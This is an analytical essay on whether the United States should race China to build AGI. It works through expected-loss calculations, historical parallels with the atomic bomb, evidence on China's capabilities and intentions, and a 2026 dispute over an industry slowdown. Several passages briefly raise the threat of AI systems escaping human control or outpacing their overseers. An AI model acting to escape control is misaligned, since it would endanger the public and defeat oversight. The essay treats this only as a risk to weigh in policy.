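If racing also carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe as bad as losing, the expected loss from racing rises by 0.2 × 100 = 20, to 25. At p = 0.3, racing still prevents an expected loss of only 15, so it is not worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile only if p is above 0.5.

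The 20 percent is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Compton's limit of three in a million would add almost nothing to C if the end of mankind were only as bad as defeat, so he evidently thought it was vastly worse. On that view, even a small chance of extinction outweighs everything else in the sum.

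Advocates of racing can make the strong reply that the rival may run the same risk anyway. An AI that escaped control in Shanghai would endanger Americans as much as one that escaped in California. If China is going to race regardless, the United States does not create the danger by joining in. Joining in adds the 20 only if China would otherwise have held back, which has probability 1 − p. At p = 0.3, that makes 0.7 × 20 = 14, for a total of 19. Racing still comes out worse than not racing, but by much less.

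| Chance of a serious rival (p) | Loss that racing averts | Cost if racing always adds the full danger | Cost if the rival would run the risk anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 25 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 25 | 11 |

With the advocates' reply included, racing is the better choice once p is above about 0.36 instead of 0.5. This figure favors the advocates because it assumes that a second racer makes the first no more reckless. The critics think competition is what makes developers cut corners. If American racing added 10 to the danger even when China was already racing, the threshold would be about 0.42.

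Either way, the danger of the technology is a much weaker objection to racing a rival that is certain to race. If p is 1 and the second racer adds no danger, racing avoids a loss of 50 and adds a loss of 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They say that no actor is guaranteed to race. That is fair, but a government can find the advocates' reply persuasive without being certain.

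### Changing what the rival does

The critics' best answer is that the United States can influence the rival's decision, which the calculation so far treats as fixed. It can do so by racing, which gives China a reason to race, or by offering an agreement.

Suppose the chance that China will race is 0.7. If the United States holds back, its expected loss is 0.7 × (100 + 20) = 84, where 100 is for defeat and 20 is for the danger of a Chinese AI escaping control. If it races, its expected loss is 0.7 × 50 for defeat, plus 20 for the danger and 5 for the cost of the effort, or 60 in total, so racing is better. But if American restraint and an agreement with inspections would lower the chance of a Chinese race to 0.4, the expected loss from holding back would be 0.4 × 120 = 48. The United States should then hold back, even though China might well cheat.

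The break-even point in this example is 0.5. The critics therefore need to show only that restraint would lower the odds of a Chinese race from 0.7 to below 0.5, not that China would keep its word. If restraint left the odds unchanged, or tempted China to go for an easy win, the advocates would be right. The disagreement about how a rival would respond matters more than the exact size of the 20 percent.

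The critics disagree on what would lower the odds. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders on both sides understood the danger, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want verification and strong penalties, perhaps severe economic sanctions. Their assumption is safer, because leaders who understand a danger can still misjudge each other.

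Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could unilaterally share its research on keeping AI under control. During the Cold War it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would make sense even if China kept racing, because it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would also harm Americans. It might also help Chinese companies build better products, since a model that reliably does what its users want is easier to sell.

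But sharing research would not let either side know whether the other was holding back. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons did not provide for inspections, so it could not correct the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

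## Whether China's position resembles wartime Germany's

How China would respond to American restraint depends partly on what it is doing now. The usual question, whether China is "racing", combines three separate ones: whether China can build AGI soon, whether it intends to build AGI or superintelligence before anyone else, and whether its government is running a crash programme to do so.

In 1942 Germany had excellent physicists but lacked the industry and materials to build a bomb during the war. Nobody in authority aimed to build one before the Allies did, and the state ran no crash programme.

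### How far behind China is

China is much closer to its rival than Germany was after 1942. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind those that companies don't release for download. This second gap is only a rough guide to China's position, but it is relevant because Chinese companies make most of the strongest downloadable models.

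A widely quoted figure makes the gap look smaller. According to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from Russian state media, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found only a 2.7 percent difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models. The index has in past years taken this comparison from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. The best models had ratings of about 1,500 in early 2026, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points. The chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is then

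1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would therefore choose the American model about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean the models were equally good. The percentage gap between the ratings means little because the ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent without any model having changed. Votes on everyday questions are also weak evidence of whether a model can work alone for hours on a hard problem.

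All these figures were several months old by late 2026, and none covers unreleased models. They all show China close behind, but they differ on how close.

China's main weakness is computing power. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who worked on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and AI chips and "meaningfully lags only on compute". According to The Decoder, Anthropic later cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China's disadvantage is smaller than Huawei's, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad.

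Anthropic gives two reasons why Chinese laboratories have stayed close despite having fewer chips. One is this access to American hardware, and the other is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, in this case collected through thousands of fake accounts. A company can catch up quickly this way but cannot get ahead by copying alone. If Anthropic is right, Chinese models could score only a few months behind American ones while China was much further from being able to build the next generation by itself.

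Anthropic has a commercial interest in this explanation. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts more weight on China's own strengths. China produces about half of the world's AI researchers and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. The report argues that withholding chips cannot offset these advantages.

China's shortage of advanced chips is the closest parallel to Germany's shortage of heavy water, and in both cases the other side has tried to make the shortage worse. But Germany never built a working reactor, whereas Chinese companies sell working AI models worldwide, so the critics cannot use the German precedent to argue that China is incapable of building AGI.

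### What Chinese leaders and companies want

The Chinese government's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The critics read this as industrial policy, and most later policy supports that reading. Yi-Ling Liu's article for the news site Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, describes the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The state's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

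China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Transformer article takes this cautious wording as a sign that the government has not committed to any particular approach. That seems right, but the government included AGI in its most important planning document, so it is no longer safe to say that Chinese leaders are uninterested in it.

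Public plans are limited evidence, since no government would publish a plan to dominate the world. But Chinese officials and state banks use these documents to decide what to support, so a government that wanted the whole country to work towards AGI would struggle to keep that goal out of them. A small secret programme could still exist.

The companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. By this measure, some people in China certainly intend to build it, and critics are wrong to write as if only Americans do.

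The Chinese companies have had much less money to spend than their American rivals, however. Zhipu raised about 2 billion dollars from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested 13 billion in OpenAI. A company that cannot buy enough advanced chips will spend less on them however much it wants AGI, so low spending is weak evidence that the Chinese companies do not mean what they say. American export controls therefore make it harder for Americans to judge China's intentions from its spending.

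Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. American companies mostly expect to get there by training language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts this will work. He and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, think an AGI must be able to act in the physical world. This disagreement is about methods, so it is hardly evidence that the scientists don't aim to build AGI.

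Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that China is running several AI races at once. In a March 2026 commentary, summarised in *China is running multiple AI races* (UDLAP's Observatorio Global), he describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines. He still favours an American response, and told Congress that it should include export controls and help with data centres, according to *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

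China may not be winning the race to adopt AI either. A Foreign Affairs article, summarised in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, argues that the United States is ahead. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, hospitals and local governments in China rushed to install its models, but analysts later found that much of the use was superficial. Some small hospitals lacked the systems to collect the data the models needed, and many rural ones still kept records on paper.

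US intelligence agencies describe China's aim much as the 2017 plan does. In their 2026 threat assessment, they judge that China wants to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, according to the Chinese state newspaper article *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, which calls the assessment "hysterical". If China has this aim, the United States has a serious competitor. But a country could become the most influential AI power by selling cheap models and robots, without being first to AGI.

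### Whether Beijing runs a crash programme

No public evidence shows that the Chinese government is running a crash programme for AGI. According to the Transformer article, a serious state-led attempt would require bringing the country's computing power under central control, and the government has made no concerted effort to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

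The openness is the more persuasive evidence. Peierls and Flyorov each judged a rival's bomb work partly by what its physicists published. Chinese laboratories still publish their research and let anyone download many of their best models. A government that thought AGI would decide the next war would probably have stopped this. Still, it might let companies publish older work while it collected chips and researchers for a secret project. Outsiders could look for well-known researchers who stop publishing and chips that disappear from commercial data centres.

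The Chinese state seems to want more control over AI. Marina Zhang (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney sees DeepSeek's release of its V4 model in April 2026 as part of Beijing's push for an AI industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers for anything from software to chips. Days later, China's planning body blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a report that the authorities had told leading AI figures not to travel to the United States.

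These measures show that China considers its AI companies and their staff strategically important. Industrial policy would explain them just as well as a race to AGI would. Similarly, the German halt to uranium sales that Einstein reported to Roosevelt was a reason to look more closely, but it did not show that Germany had a plan for a bomb.

In 2026 the US government was also protecting its AI industry, restricting exports and paying for research, and it had not taken control of the country's AI chips or started a known AGI project. If these facts mean that the United States is not running a crash programme, they should mean the same for China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. There is far better public evidence for the race among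 the companies.

The lack of a state programme is less reassuring for AI than it was for the bomb. Once the German Army gave up in 1942, nobody else in Germany could have built a bomb. Even if the Chinese government never orders an AGI project, DeepSeek or Alibaba may get close to AGI, and the state could then take over their work. Critics who cite the German precedent tend to consider only the government's decision, which is just part of the question for AI.

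China may resemble the Soviet Union of 1943 more closely than it resembles wartime Germany. Like Stalin before Hiroshima, the Chinese government has capable scientists and knows what its rival is doing, but has not committed itself to an all-out effort. Chinese companies are much nearer the frontier than Kurchatov's laboratory was, so the government could probably change course faster. Rendall and colleagues fear that it might change course if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

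### Who promoted the idea of a race

People in American business had long claimed that China was racing when Jacob Helberg, a congressional commissioner, told Reuters the same in 2024. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace the history of this claim in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), on which Liu based her article for Transformer. They follow what technology companies and their allies told the public and Congress, what policies they wanted in return, and who among them moved between industry, think tanks and government. This method can show who made a claim and who stood to gain from it, but it cannot easily show how much the claim changed policy, since officials may have had their own reasons.

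American alarm began with China's 2017 plan, and comparisons with the Manhattan Project soon followed. According to a New Yorker report that the Transformer article cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". No such Chinese project has come to light since.

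Other companies used the threat from China for different purposes. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, cited China when they asked for more defence spending on AI. Both won large contracts, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

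Under President Biden the idea supported controls on the chips China could buy, and under President Trump it became an argument against regulation at home. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on safety tests for powerful models, warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI plan, including in its request for looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Anthropic and Google also wrote about competition with China in their comments. By 2026 marketing agencies were offering influencers about $5,000 for a TikTok video about the Chinese threat, according to the People's Daily article, which relies on an investigation by Wired.

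The companies disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China because it thinks whoever builds powerful AI first could gain a lasting advantage. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling them. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The idea of a race has been used to justify both banning chip sales and expanding them, so it does little to settle which policy is right. Each company has mostly used it to support a policy it had other reasons to want.

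The study's supporters can accept that self-interest does not make a company's claim false and still discount its warnings, because a warning is weak evidence if the speaker would give it in any case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is racing. Suppose also that a company would warn of a race with 90 percent probability if there were one and 80 percent if there were not. After hearing the warning, that person should raise the estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33 percent. The company's motive gives no reason to lower it below 30 percent.

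Yi-Ling Liu questions the companies' motives, but she also argues from Chinese policy that they have misunderstood China. She grants that some of them sincerely believe in the threat. Some of Biden's senior officials seem to have believed in it too, perhaps under the influence of advisers who had an interest in promoting it. These officials stressed competition with China in private conversations with reporters as well as in public.

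Critics of the race have interests as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and also funded some of the research institutes whose influence the article describes. Chinese state media have an interest in telling Americans that China is no threat. But neither side's motives can establish what China is doing. Szilard had no commercial interest in 1939 and still overestimated Germany.

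### The dispute over slowing down

The premise that the United States was racing China mattered a great deal in September 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for a slowdown. On 12 September, Dario Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and could become too advanced for people to control. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, agreeing on the pace of progress within the industry, and then seeking international cooperation. Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

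Amodei still aimed to stay ahead of China. He asked the government to tighten chip controls and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and he told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too, as Sputnik relayed from Reuters. His company, Anthropic, had argued earlier in 2026 that better controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that such a lead would also help it engage Chinese experts on safety.

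This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a big lead has time to stop and fix problems. The size of the lead explains why Amodei wants the controls as well as the slowdown. If America is seven months ahead and China keeps moving at the same speed, a six-month pause would use up nearly all of America's lead. With an 18-month lead, America would still be a year ahead after the pause.

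If China's laboratories stay close partly by copying American models, however, they would have less to copy during an American pause and would slow down as they reached the frontier. Anthropic's explanation of China's progress therefore makes an American slowdown look less dangerous than Amodei's dilemma suggests. If the Asia Society is right that China has deep strengths of its own, a slowdown would be as dangerous as he suggests.

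President Trump rejected the proposal the next day. He told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He said the authorities could "put guardrails" on AI but thought that negative forces were exaggerating dangers that might never materialise. On 14 September he repeated the line on social media and wrote that China was the only one happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. In another post he claimed that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot", as Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reports.

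Other officials agreed with him. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought a moratorium would cost America its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold companies accountable for what they built but also to stay ahead of China. Bessent had described China as "trailing substantially" in remarks that Brookings quotes.

A large lead is a poor argument against slowing down. If Trump and Bessent are right about the size of the American lead, the United States has more room to pause than Amodei thinks. Their case against slowing down would be stronger if China were about to overtake, which they deny. They could answer that the lead exists only because the United States has not slowed down, but then they would need to say how quickly a pause would erode it, and neither gave a figure.

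Chinese commentators and some Trump allies both saw the companies' proposal as self-serving. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that the leaders wanted to turn a temporary advantage into permanent rules. It notes that Anthropic was preparing a huge stock-market listing and had signed contracts for enormous amounts of computing power, and it quotes Sacks calling the proposal "a regulatory capture". Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Sputnik quotes, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to stop while it kept going.

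They are partly right, since Amodei said openly that he wanted America to stay ahead. But the companies had for years used the race with China to argue for more money and less regulation, and a slowdown would mean less money and more regulation for them. When Anthropic argues against its apparent interest, its warning deserves more weight than its earlier ones about China, though less than it would if Anthropic had stopped building.

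The two governments did talk about AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that they had agreed to hold talks. The Chinese statement called the talks simply an AI dialogue. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* complains that the meeting was mostly about trade and resources and produced little of substance on AI. It goes too far in suggesting that the threat from China must therefore be a pretence, because American and Soviet leaders also met many times without settling the nuclear arms race.

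Trump's slogan also depends on the idea that a lead in AI brings dominance. He did not explain what winning would mean. His administration had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which makes much more sense if winning means selling American technology everywhere than if the first country to reach AGI will rule the others. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race.

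In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, describes the belief that the first to reach AGI wins as a narrative that has led both countries into a struggle. Chan expects the long-run winner to be whoever turns AI into broad economic and social gains, so having the most powerful model would not be enough. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence.

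The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to these doubts. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Those who expect more from AI would reply that America had few bombs then and did not want another war. They would say a superintelligence could disarm a rival without a war, though nobody has shown this.
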